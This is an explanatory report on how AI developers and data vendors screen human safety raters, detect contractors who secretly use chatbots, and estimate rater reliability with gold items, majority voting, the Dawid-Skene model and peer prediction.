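A work sample requires less guesswork, because the candidate does a small amount of the actual job. OpenAI described this kind of test in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company chose about 40 contractors from candidates it found through Upwork and Scale AI.

OpenAI first had candidates mark which texts were sensitive, for example because they were violent or sexual, and then rank several model answers to the same prompt. It compared their labels and rankings with those of its own researchers. Next, the candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, the candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two tasks and an average score of 6 on the third, but treated these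 as rough thresholds and made the final choice by judgement.

The first three tasks closely resemble what safety raters do, but they reward candidates for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers. A paediatric nurse who knew that a popular answer gave the wrong dose could have lost marks for saying so. (The candidates also took the test before ChatGPT existed, so cheating was much harder than it would be now.)

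OpenAI wanted people who hadn't produced the training data to judge the model, so it hired a second group of contractors. They came from the same sources as the first group but didn't take the screening test. They agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with about 73% for the screened group, so there is no sign that screening made raters more consistent. It may still have made them more accurate, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

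For medical work, OpenAI later relied much more on professional qualifications. In 2025 it released HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions, which it built with 262 physicians. Between them, the physicians had practised in 60 countries, had trained in 26 specialties and spoke 49 languages. They wrote the rubrics for scoring answers in 5,000 conversations.

Physicians are much better suited to writing these rubrics than general contractors, but totals like these don't show whether a paediatrician wrote the rubric for a question about a toddler. Another developer copying this approach should check each physician's licence, ask each one to write a trial rubric in their own specialty, and have a second physician in that specialty mark it. The second physician might reasonably disagree with the first, so a single low mark shouldn't rule anyone out.

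### Do entry requirements measure anything?

In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that many entry requirements are poor substitutes for the skills employers want. They drew on interviews with 52 people in the United States who had posted AI-related tasks online, mostly on Mechanical Turk. One interviewee accepted workers whose past employers had approved at least 95% of their work, while two others required 98% and 99%. The minimum number of completed tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. Some interviewees had copied their requirements from academic papers or online forums.

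The researchers object that people measure the same quality in different ways, so a worker can qualify for one job but not for an almost identical one. They also object that nobody has shown that the requirements measure what they are supposed to. Some requirements could even exclude the most skilled workers. For example, someone who spends all day drawing boxes around objects in photos will be much faster than the employer who set the minimum time, and may lose her pay for working too quickly.

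These are good reasons for suspicion, but the interviews can't show whether the requirements work, because the researchers didn't measure anyone's accuracy. Approval rates could still be useful even though interviewees disagreed about the right threshold. Both 95% and 99% might keep out careless workers, with the stricter threshold also turning away more good ones. One interviewee had calculated that paying a premium for workers with Amazon's "Masters" status was cheaper because their results were so much better, but others thought the status meant little.

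*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) compared Mechanical Turk workers who had taken a qualification test with workers who had Masters status, using an easy and a difficult version of a labelling task. Workers who had taken the difficult test were more accurate on both versions of the task. Masters did well on the easy version, but on the difficult one they were less accurate than people who had passed a test.

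Earlier work had suggested choosing workers who justify their answers in more complex prose, but in pilot experiments for *Cicero* (2018), a system in which workers debate their answers, this requirement had little effect on quality and greatly reduced the number of available workers. The researchers replaced it with a training quiz that workers had to pass, and after that found no significant link between the complexity of workers' writing and their initial accuracy.

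Rothschild's criticism therefore holds for some requirements and not others. Hartmann learned almost nothing from a ticked "English language" box, and complex prose was little better. Questions about code distinguished programmers from non-programmers very well, and a difficult labelling test predicted labelling accuracy. Requirements seem to work best when they are close to the job. Unfortunately, such tests are also the easiest for a chatbot to pass when unsupervised, whereas it can't add a name to the nursing register. A vendor has good reason to confirm the nurse's training on the register and to use a live conversation about real examples to find out whether she can apply it.

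Rothschild and colleagues want common standards for entry requirements, independent audits and pay for time spent on tests. They also suggest trial periods, which a vendor could use to find out whether its own test works. Vendors normally see work only from people who passed, so they can't tell how the others would have done. A vendor could pay a random sample of those who failed to do the same trial work as those who passed, and have known experts mark all of it without being told who did it. If the two groups did equally well, the vendor could drop the test.

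## How many contractors use AI to do the work, and what prevents it?

A nurse who has proved her identity, her Spanish and her training can still use a chatbot on her first day to choose between the two answers about the four-year-old. At $70 an hour plus a 35% mark-up, and at 20 comparisons an hour, the developer pays nearly $5 for each choice, when it could have used the chatbot directly for far less.

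If the contractor isn't a nurse, the chatbot also hides their lack of nursing skill. Someone who has never treated a child can submit a sensible choice with a paragraph about weight and fever, and nobody will notice until the chatbot makes a mistake that a nurse would have caught.

### Copying an answer and getting help with one

Contractors use AI in several ways, and some do much more damage than others. In the simplest case, the nurse pastes in the mother's message and both answers, asks which is better, and submits the AI's choice as her own. Cox reports that contractors on OpenAI's projects are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less eager to flatter and agree with users. Asking ChatGPT which reply is better is especially self-defeating on those projects, because the contractor is relying on the same system whose sycophancy she is supposed to correct.

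Machine translation can be nearly as bad. A rater who can't read Spanish may translate the conversation and judge it in English. But the translation program may give only one meaning of *constipado*, or turn *quitarme de en medio* into "get out of the way", so the rater never sees the ambiguity that the developer is paying her to resolve.

Grammar help is mostly harmless. If the nurse from Bucharest decides which answer is safer, explains why in imperfect English and lets a program correct her spelling, the judgement is still hers. Looking up a dose in the medicine's official leaflet is good practice. Asking a chatbot is riskier, because that chatbot may make the same mistake as the one whose answer she is judging.

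### The 2023 experiments

The best-known figures date from the summer of 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical research paper in about 100 words. They chose the task because it is laborious for people but easy for chatbots. They also recorded the workers' keystrokes and pasting.

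To spot AI summaries, the researchers trained their own detector on 128 summaries written by people for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The detector was right 99% of the time on examples kept out of its training. They then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It rated 21 (46%) as at least 50% likely to be AI text, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The study's headline range of 33% to 46% comes from these two cutoffs. Allowing for the small sample as well, the true share could have been from about 20% to 61%.

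The keystroke records support the detector's results. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human. Thirteen pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract, so those workers had evidently pasted text from somewhere else. The detector flagged ten of the 13.

The team soon repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* puts AI use there at about 35%, with a margin of error of several points. The detector flagged 55% of summaries from workers who had pasted text and 9% from those who hadn't. Some of the flagged summaries in the second group may have been false alarms, and others may have come from people who retyped a chatbot's answer.

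In a second Prolific experiment, the researchers tried to prevent AI use. They randomly split 720 workers into nine groups, which combined three kinds of request with three levels of obstacle. A preprint of the study by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gives the estimated share of AI summaries in each group:

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
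| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct instruction with an obstacle cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to about 16%. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences in the table mean little. Across all nine groups, the direct instruction and both obstacles had a measurable effect, but politely asking people to use their own words did not.

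The researchers also asked everyone afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. With no obstacle and no request, 15.8% said yes. With no obstacle and a direct instruction not to use it, only 3.0% did, although the detector's estimate had barely fallen. The instruction seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use. It also told workers that the researchers would be monitoring, which gave anyone who had cheated a good reason to deny it. Of the 31 workers who finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it.

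### Summarising is not rating

None of these figures is an estimate for safety raters. A rater may only have to click on the better answer, so a chatbot saves her less writing, but it can still save her a lot of reading. Two 500-word answers take about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and a few seconds to paste into a chatbot. If she also has to justify her choice, the temptation to use one may be as strong as it was for the people summarising abstracts. But that is a guess, and people who find a task interesting, or are afraid of losing $70 an hour, may equally turn out to copy much less.

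Asking workers directly covers more kinds of task but relies on their honesty. For *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Prolific twice. Reported use did not change over time, but it was much higher on Mechanical Turk than on the other two platforms. In the summary experiments, workers also pasted text into more of the summaries on Mechanical Turk (89%) than on Prolific (53%). A vendor should be wary of applying any one platform's figure to its own contractors, because platforms differ and because most people in the survey mainly filled in questionnaires, which is not much like judging a chatbot's medical advice.

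A survey published in June 2026 asked researchers instead. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, heard from 155 of them, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. That is a share of researchers, not of workers or answers. Someone who found one pasted answer in fifty projects counts the same as someone who had to throw out half a dataset. The researchers who answered may also have been the ones most bothered by the problem, while some of the other 56 may have missed it. (Nine of the 155 said that they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

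Of the 44 who noticed AI use, 41 had expected it, and about three-quarters of those took precautions, most often by warning workers or adding questions that test attention. When they found AI answers anyway, 25 excluded them, 17 rejected the submissions and 13 took no action.

More recent figures for workers are scarce. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. That is about twice the share who admitted using it in the unrestricted group in 2023, but the comparison is rough because the 2023 question was about a single task. Velutharambath and colleagues also say that researchers still know little about how AI use varies by type of task. The best available evidence on AI use in rating tasks is therefore testimony.

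### Dismissals from OpenAI projects

A New Scientist investigation found that many people who train the most advanced AI models break company rules by using chatbots such as ChatGPT to do their tasks, according to a summary in Albanian, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, July 2026).

The fullest account, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), appeared two months later on the technology news site 404 Media. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had been removed from projects for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI said they had felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost". This contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a termination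 letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

One document sets rules for contractors who review others' work. These reviewers must not use AI, even Grammarly or AI translation, to review work or write feedback. They must also not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". Instead, they look for signs such as repeated words, chatbot-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. Reviewers must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because that would help cheats hide it.

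Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using chatbots to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that when it confirms misuse by contractors, "we immediately remove them from the project". In the statement, Mercor didn't explain how it confirms misuse or say how many people it has removed. OpenAI declined to comment.

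These accounts are good evidence that the practice exists and that vendors dismiss people for it, but they don't give a rate. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to one document, so "tons" could mean 50 people (0.5%) or 2,000 (20%). One source said that contractors often post examples in group chats and ask whether AI wrote them, and that the answer is usually yes. But people post examples that already look suspicious, and a colleague's opinion doesn't prove that AI wrote them.

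A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, described sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst one to sabotage the training. "It does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," the contractor said, in a passage that Slashdot (2026) quoted under the same headline. No check for AI use would catch this, though it might do more harm than copying from a good chatbot. One anonymous account doesn't show that such sabotage is common.

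### What detectors miss

OpenAI's reviewers have good reason to avoid AI-text detectors. Veselovsky and colleagues tested GPTZero on ten summaries written by ChatGPT, and it flagged six. They noted that OpenAI's detector at the time recognised only 26% of AI-written text. Scale AI had nevertheless advised supervisors on the Bulba Experts programme to use a similar tool, ZeroGPT.

The team's own detector did far better because they built it for one task, with examples that people had certainly written. A vendor starting a project now has no stock of justifications from before ChatGPT. It could pay people to write some under supervision, but it would have to do so again for each new kind of task and keep up with new models. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, detectors get much worse when someone rewords the text or the subject changes, and they do even worse on text that a person and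 a chatbot wrote together. Only five of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use had relied on a detector.

Contractors can also tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. In a forum thread started by Infrapink, users quote a news article about two AI trainers called Alice and Bob. Alice says that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. Bob says that he used AI against the rules while working for Outlier, which then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. He looked for chatbots in screenshots of people's desktops, while management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. Pseudonymous accounts reposted on a forum are weak evidence, but anyone can test Alice's method in a minute, and it would probably defeat a reviewer who looks for em dashes.

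Typing and pasting records can help detect AI use, but they work best when contractors write long answers. Even then, pasting doesn't prove that a contractor used AI. On Mechanical Turk, 26 of the 41 summaries with pasted text fell below the detector's stricter threshold, and many workers had reused phrases from the abstract. On one of Ruth Fowler's projects, managers preferred justifications copied word for word from the scoring guidelines. Pasting would be routine on a project like that, and honest contractors' answers would look alike. A contractor can also avoid pasting by reading a chatbot's answer on her phone and typing it out.

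Speed is another weak clue. Workers who admitted using AI in the Prolific experiment took 21.9% less time than the others. On a ten-minute task, that is a difference of about two minutes, and competent people easily differ by more. An experienced nurse may spot a dangerous dose in twenty seconds and be wrongly suspected of using AI. The difference also disappeared once the researchers made AI harder to use.

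Text detectors can't be used when contractors only click on an answer. A vendor can still analyse the choices, and *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring how much information they add beyond an AI's answers.

### False accusations

The instruction to judge the overall pattern makes sense. Suppose a nurse writes 200 justifications a month without help, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest text. If the errors are independent, she has an 87% chance of at least one false flag that month (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), so a vendor that dismissed people after a single flag would soon lose nearly all its honest contractors. But she would average only about two flags a month, while someone who copied half their justifications would average about 61 if the detector caught 60% of copied text. A vendor that investigated only people with more than ten flags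 a month would almost never investigate the honest nurse.

This works only if honest people rarely write like a chatbot. The nurse from Bucharest may have learned English from textbooks, and may write correct but rather general sentences and repeat the few medical phrases she is sure of. If a detector or a suspicious reviewer flags 20% of what she writes, she will collect about 40 flags a month without using a chatbot. Reading more of her work will only strengthen the false suspicion, because she consistently writes this way.

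The 20% is invented, and Mercor's statement gives no error rate for any group of contractors. But the signs on the reviewers' list fit many second-language writers, whom multilingual safety projects need. The ban on Grammarly adds to the difficulty, because a reviewer with excellent Spanish but shaky English can't use it to correct her feedback, and her mistakes may make her look less competent than she is. The ban has a practical defence, since grammar programs now rewrite whole sentences and nobody can easily tell a polished paragraph from a generated one.

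Keeping the clues secret makes a mistaken accusation hard to answer. A contractor who doesn't know that her punctuation caused the suspicion can't point out that she has always written that way. A reviewer could still hear her side without revealing the clues, for example by calling to ask why she preferred the answer about fluids. If she made the choice herself, she should be able to talk about it, though she may not remember one task among two hundred. Skipping the call is cheaper for the vendor. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 17 had blocked workers, and Velutharambath and colleagues worry about punishing people based on unreliable signals.

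### What still works as a deterrent

The obstacles from 2023 work less well now. Current AI tools have little trouble with text shown as an image or with the picture questions for programmers. The published version of the Prolific study already warned that such tools were appearing. Disabling paste also prevents the vendor from seeing who would have pasted, so the vendor has to choose between making copying harder and making it easier to detect.

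A clear ban on AI use is still worth having because it costs nothing, had some effect in the experiment, and lets honest contractors know what isn't allowed. But a vendor can't conclude that the ban has worked just because contractors don't confess to using AI.

Changing the job may do more to prevent AI use. Paying by the task rewards a contractor for every minute she saves. If a comparison pays $5 and takes five minutes, or two with a chatbot, copying the chatbot's answer raises her income from $60 to $150 an hour. Under hourly pay, which Mercor uses, she gains nothing by finishing early unless there is a quota or she bills for time she didn't work. She may still copy because she is tired or bored, as the dismissed contractor apparently was. Many of the researchers surveyed recommended short, meaningful tasks for this reason, and two mentioned fair pay or enough time. Their advice is sensible,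 but it is opinion rather than a measured effect.

Supervision is the strongest remedy. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when unaided human answers are crucial, and one researcher in their survey preferred a small in-house group with random checks. Few vendors could watch ten thousand people all day, but a vendor could supervise a dozen known Spanish speakers for the few hundred self-harm conversations where the developer most needs a human reading, and accept more uncertainty about the rest.

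### Would contractors do better work with help?

In the Prolific experiment, the summaries classified as AI-written kept 40.1% of the abstracts' important keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others. Workers told directly not to use AI kept fewer keywords, perhaps because they became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. In Hartmann's pronoun study, the best AI model was also far more accurate than the filtered human participants. A developer who wants correct answers to questions like these may get worse data by banning AI.

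In the June 2026 survey, 61 of the 120 researchers who gave an opinion thought AI help could be acceptable in some circumstances. Twenty-two mentioned polishing grammar, ten factual tasks, and six support for people working in a second language. Only 14 said AI use was never acceptable, often arguing that if a chatbot's answer is good enough, there is no reason to pay people.

That argument is strongest for judgements about what people find harmful, frightening or kind. The AI summaries were also much more alike than the human ones. A hundred raters who consult the same chatbot provide something closer to one opinion than to a hundred independent ones, and they will share its mistakes. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) reports 9,587 judgements from 321 people about whether Reddit users were in distress, based on posts from six communities, including veterans, mothers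 and fathers. When a community's own raters saw no distress or only mild distress, AI models with downloadable weights agreed with them 31% to 44% of the time, mostly because the models rated the distress as more severe.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also leaned that way, while Claude Opus 4 was more conservative. Of the combined ratings from people outside the communities, 18% were too high and 19% too low. Those errors partly cancel out across many posts, whereas errors copied from a model would add up. The study didn't involve raters using AI, and newer models may judge distress better. Even so, a developer trying to teach a chatbot when to take a message seriously could end up with one that sends mildly unhappy people to a crisis line.

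Allowing raters to use AI doesn't ensure that they will use it critically. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 people who labelled texts on which reasonable people can disagree. Some saw an AI's suggested labels and others worked alone. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. People also followed them so often that the overall mix of labels changed significantly.

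Labels produced with AI help can inflate a model's scores when they are used to test it. Suppose that unaided raters would agree with a model on 70 of 100 conversations. If raters see the model's suggestions first and switch to its answer on half of the other 30, agreement rises to 85 even though the model hasn't changed. Schroeder and colleagues found that AI models scored significantly better against labels that people had produced with AI help.

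A vendor could get some of the benefit by having the nurse record her own choice before she sees the chatbot's. If the chatbot then points out that the dose is too high for a child of that weight, she can change her mind, and the record will show both answers. The vendor could also let her correct her grammar with a tool that saves the original text, so she could show it to a suspicious reviewer. Neither step would stop her from consulting another chatbot beforehand, but she would have less reason to hide the help she needs.

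## Can the work itself show who is competent?

After the nurse has worked for a month, the vendor has several hundred of her ratings, which it didn't have when it interviewed her. It can compare them with known answers, other raters' choices, or the judgement of an expert who redoes some of the tasks.

### Gold items

The simplest comparison uses gold items, the tasks with known answers. Suppose the vendor mixes 20 of them into the nurse's 400 ratings, each a choice between two chatbot answers, and requires at least 16 correct answers. The calculation is the same as for the ten-question quiz on children's medicines. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, and one who is right 60% of the time has a 5% chance. With only five gold items and a pass mark of four, the weaker rater's chance rises to 34%.

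Using 20 gold items per 400 labels fits a rule of thumb quoted in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker gives. The rule comes from tasks such as estimating a product's price, so it is only a rough guide for safety work. The vendor also needs a large stock of gold items, because workers recognise and flag repeated ones.

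Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold item for preference data must have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary work. If careful people would split evenly between two answers, a rater's choice doesn't show whether they were paying attention. In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, they compared ordinary-looking gold items with items that told people which option to select. People who got all the gold items right were more accurate on the rest of the work than people who missed one, and the gap was larger with the ordinary-looking items.

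To find gold items cheaply, Liu and colleagues score comparisons with a reward model, keep those where it is most confident, and suggest having experts remove the bad ones. On most of six datasets, the reward model matched the human choice on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth. But this method selects easy items. They will catch someone who clicks at random, but a chatbot or a person who knows no nursing can probably answer them. The method might never select the question about the four-year-old, where so much depends on one word.

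A known pass mark also encourages raters to do just enough to pass. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, the company pays a bonus for passing, and the rater weighs the money against the effort. The company's loss from not observing her effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items, because a more precise test lets her aim closer to the pass mark. Increasing the gold items from 20 to 80 would cut that loss by somewhat more than half.

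### When the gold answer is wrong

Someone has to supply the known answers used to check workers. OpenAI used its own researchers' labels when it screened contractors for InstructGPT. Pavlick and colleagues used paired Wikipedia titles, which may have produced some bad results for Russian.

Wrong gold answers do the most harm to good raters. If two of the 20 gold answers are wrong, the chance that the rater who is right 90% of the time passes falls from 96% to 77%, and if four are wrong it falls to 31%. She matches a wrong answer only when she makes a mistake herself, while someone who shares the gold-writer's misunderstanding does well. For example, *constipado* can mean "constipated" in Mexico, so if a gold-writer in Madrid has treated every use of it as a cold, the vendor will lose its best Mexican raters first.

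Four wrong answers in 20 is plausible. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse found about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading. The experts who checked the questions before release spent only a few minutes on each.

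More time and better-matched experts don't necessarily solve this. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist worked on topics in which they had published, and knew that hidden test items would affect their pay. They got only 60.8% of those items right. Four-fifths of the items contained planted errors, so the test mostly measured whether specialists noticed errors in plausible sentences. Safety raters need that skill too, though most of their material is less technical.

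Planting errors is a practical way to make gold items, because it is easier to confirm that a change made a sentence wrong than to check the whole sentence from scratch. A vendor could take an answer that a paediatrician has approved and change 240 milligrams of paracetamol to 2,400. The vendor would also need subtler errors, since many people with no medical training would spot that one.

When many raters choose the same answer over the gold one, the gold answer may be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for AI models, flagged questions where at least half of the models chose the same unofficial answer. An automated verifier checked about 1,000 of these and judged the official answer wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. A vendor should therefore re-examine a gold item that most of its good raters fail, but it shouldn't adopt their answer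 without checking it.

### Majority voting

Most tasks have no known answer, so vendors often give the same task to several raters and accept the most common choice. If each of three raters is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Voting therefore raises 70% accuracy to 78% but lowers 40% accuracy to 35%. Unqualified raters can be right less than half the time if the wrong answer sounds more confident.

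| Number of raters | Majority accuracy if each is right 70% of the time | Majority accuracy if each is right 40% of the time | Accuracy if all copy one AI that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 70% |

The copiers in the last column agree perfectly, so hiring more of them does not improve the results. In a group of three, two copiers decide every result, even if the third rater is a nurse who is right 90% of the time.

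Inter-rater agreement is a poor measure of quality. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Good raters can get a low score after correction for chance when nearly all the items have the same label, as often happens in safety data. Suppose 95% of conversations are harmless and two raters are each right 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of conversations, but two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 76%. The usual correction divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.82 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

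Measuring agreement may not reveal an AI among human raters. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human rater at a time with an AI and recalculated the group's agreement. For film ratings, the change was small enough for the AI to count as statistically equivalent to a person. For fact-checks of political claims, they couldn't establish equivalence, but this doesn't show that the AI stood out.

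### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting counts the nurse and a guesser equally. A vendor could give her vote more weight, but Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues note in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) that accurate weights are hard to estimate. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate raters' reliability without an answer key in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wrote about medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things.

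Their model assumes that each item has an unknown true label and that each rater has an error table. The table gives the probability that the rater will choose each label when the true label is, say, "harmful" or "safe". The model can therefore distinguish a rater who misses harmful conversations from one who labels safe conversations harmful, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

If the vendor already knows the tables, it can calculate the probability of each label by multiplication. Passonneau and Carpenter give a numerical example, which works like this if the two labels are "harmful" and "safe" and 20% of conversations are harmful:

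| Rater | Chance of saying "harmful" if it is harmful | Chance of saying "harmful" if it is safe | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Safe |

The vendor multiplies the share of harmful conversations by the chance that each rater would vote as they did if the conversation were harmful, which gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The same calculation for safe conversations gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the conversation is harmful is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three raters voted "harmful".

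In practice, the vendor knows neither the raters' error tables nor the true labels. It starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error table from the current labels, uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Toloka, a data vendor, publishes software that does this.

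Suppose that Ana, Bruno and Carla each rate the same 100 conversations:

| Ana | Bruno | Carla | Number of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | 52 |
| Safe | Harmful | Safe | 12 |
| Safe | Safe | Harmful | 12 |
| Safe | Harmful | Harmful | 4 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | 20 |

The majority vote labels 24 conversations harmful, including the four that Ana called safe. Measured against those labels, Ana misses four of the 24 and raises no false alarms, while Bruno and Carla each wrongly flag 12 of the 76 safe conversations. With these tables, the four disputed conversations have a 68% chance of being harmful. Because that is below 100%, the next estimates of the tables give Ana a lower error rate and Bruno and Carla higher ones. The probability falls to 54%, then 47%, and eventually settles at 31%.

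By then, the estimates show Bruno and Carla each wrongly flagging about 19% of the safe conversations. If their mistakes were independent, they would overlap by chance on about three of the 79 safe conversations, which accounts for most of the four disputed cases.

Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to label the meanings of 45 words in many sentences, with up to 25 online raters per sentence. It produced confident labels for most sentences, even for words that had produced poor agreement among trained annotators, and collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. However, the model calculates this confidence itself, so the confidence is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

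### When the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this on the grounds that online workers generally don't know one another and often live far apart. But raters in Madrid and Manila can paste the same question into the same chatbot, so distance no longer guarantees independence.

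If Bruno and Carla both copy one AI, the calculation scores them as perfect because they never disagree. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and an honest nurse working with them is right 90% of the time. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she matches it on only 66% of two-option items (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so the vendor's records will show her as the weakest of the three.

The method also depends on most raters being better than chance. With two possible labels, a solution with the labels swapped throughout and the error tables reversed would fit the ratings just as well. Starting from the majority vote steers the calculation towards the solution in which most raters are right. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many raters deliberately give wrong answers. Unqualified raters who keep choosing the wrong answer when it sounds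 more confident have the same effect.

There may also be too little data. A seven-point scale gives each rater a table with 49 entries, and 30 ratings are too few to estimate them reliably. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a simplified but very useful version of reality, but adds that it is hard to say in general how good a solution the alternating steps will reach.

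Gold items make a bad solution less likely. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting error tables for two AI classifiers. A vendor could do the same for its contractors, as long as the gold items are as hard as the rest of the work. If they are easier, a contractor who copies answers will start with a table that shows very few errors.

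### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores raters by how much their answers help predict one another's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies the method to AI models, describes it as relying on honest and informative answers being better predictors of other people's.

Counting how often raters agree doesn't show who is competent. If 5% of messages are toxic, a rater who marks everything "not toxic" without reading it will agree with a careful colleague 95% of the time. One version of peer prediction therefore also compares the rater's answer on one message with the colleague's answer on a different one, and subtracts this second rate of agreement from the first. The rater who reads nothing agrees 95% of the time in both comparisons and scores zero. Two raters who are always right agree on every shared message but on only 90.5% of mismatched pairs (0.95² + 0.05²),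 so they score 0.095.

Raters who use the same chatbot can defeat a check that scores them on how well their answers predict each other's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* by having the vendor ask an AI to label the items too, then comparing raters only within groups of items that the AI gave the same label.

One way to score two raters is to take how often they agree on the same conversation and subtract how often their labels match on different conversations. Suppose an AI calls 100 conversations safe, but careful people would call ten of them harmful. Two careful raters agree on all 100, and their labels for different conversations match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so they score 0.18. Someone who copies the AI calls all 100 safe. Her labels match a careful rater's 90% of the time in both comparisons,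 so she scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works against any form of cheating, up to a small error, if the vendor's AI labels account for nearly everything the copiers' answers share with one another and with the truth. They tested that condition with five AI models on 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, and it generally did not hold. Even separate runs of the same model had more in common than the condition allows.

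A weaker condition is enough if cheats copy the AI's answer or guess on some or all items, rather than mixing its answer with their own judgement. Once the vendor accounts for the AI labels, two honest people's answers must still have more in common than a copier's answers have with those of an honest person or another copier. This generally held when the vendor used the same model as the copiers. If the vendor doesn't know which model the copiers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and taking the lowest.

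To test detection, they replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the average chance that a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

| Task | Simple agreement | Dawid-Skene | Peer prediction without AI labels | Peer prediction with AI labels |
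|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

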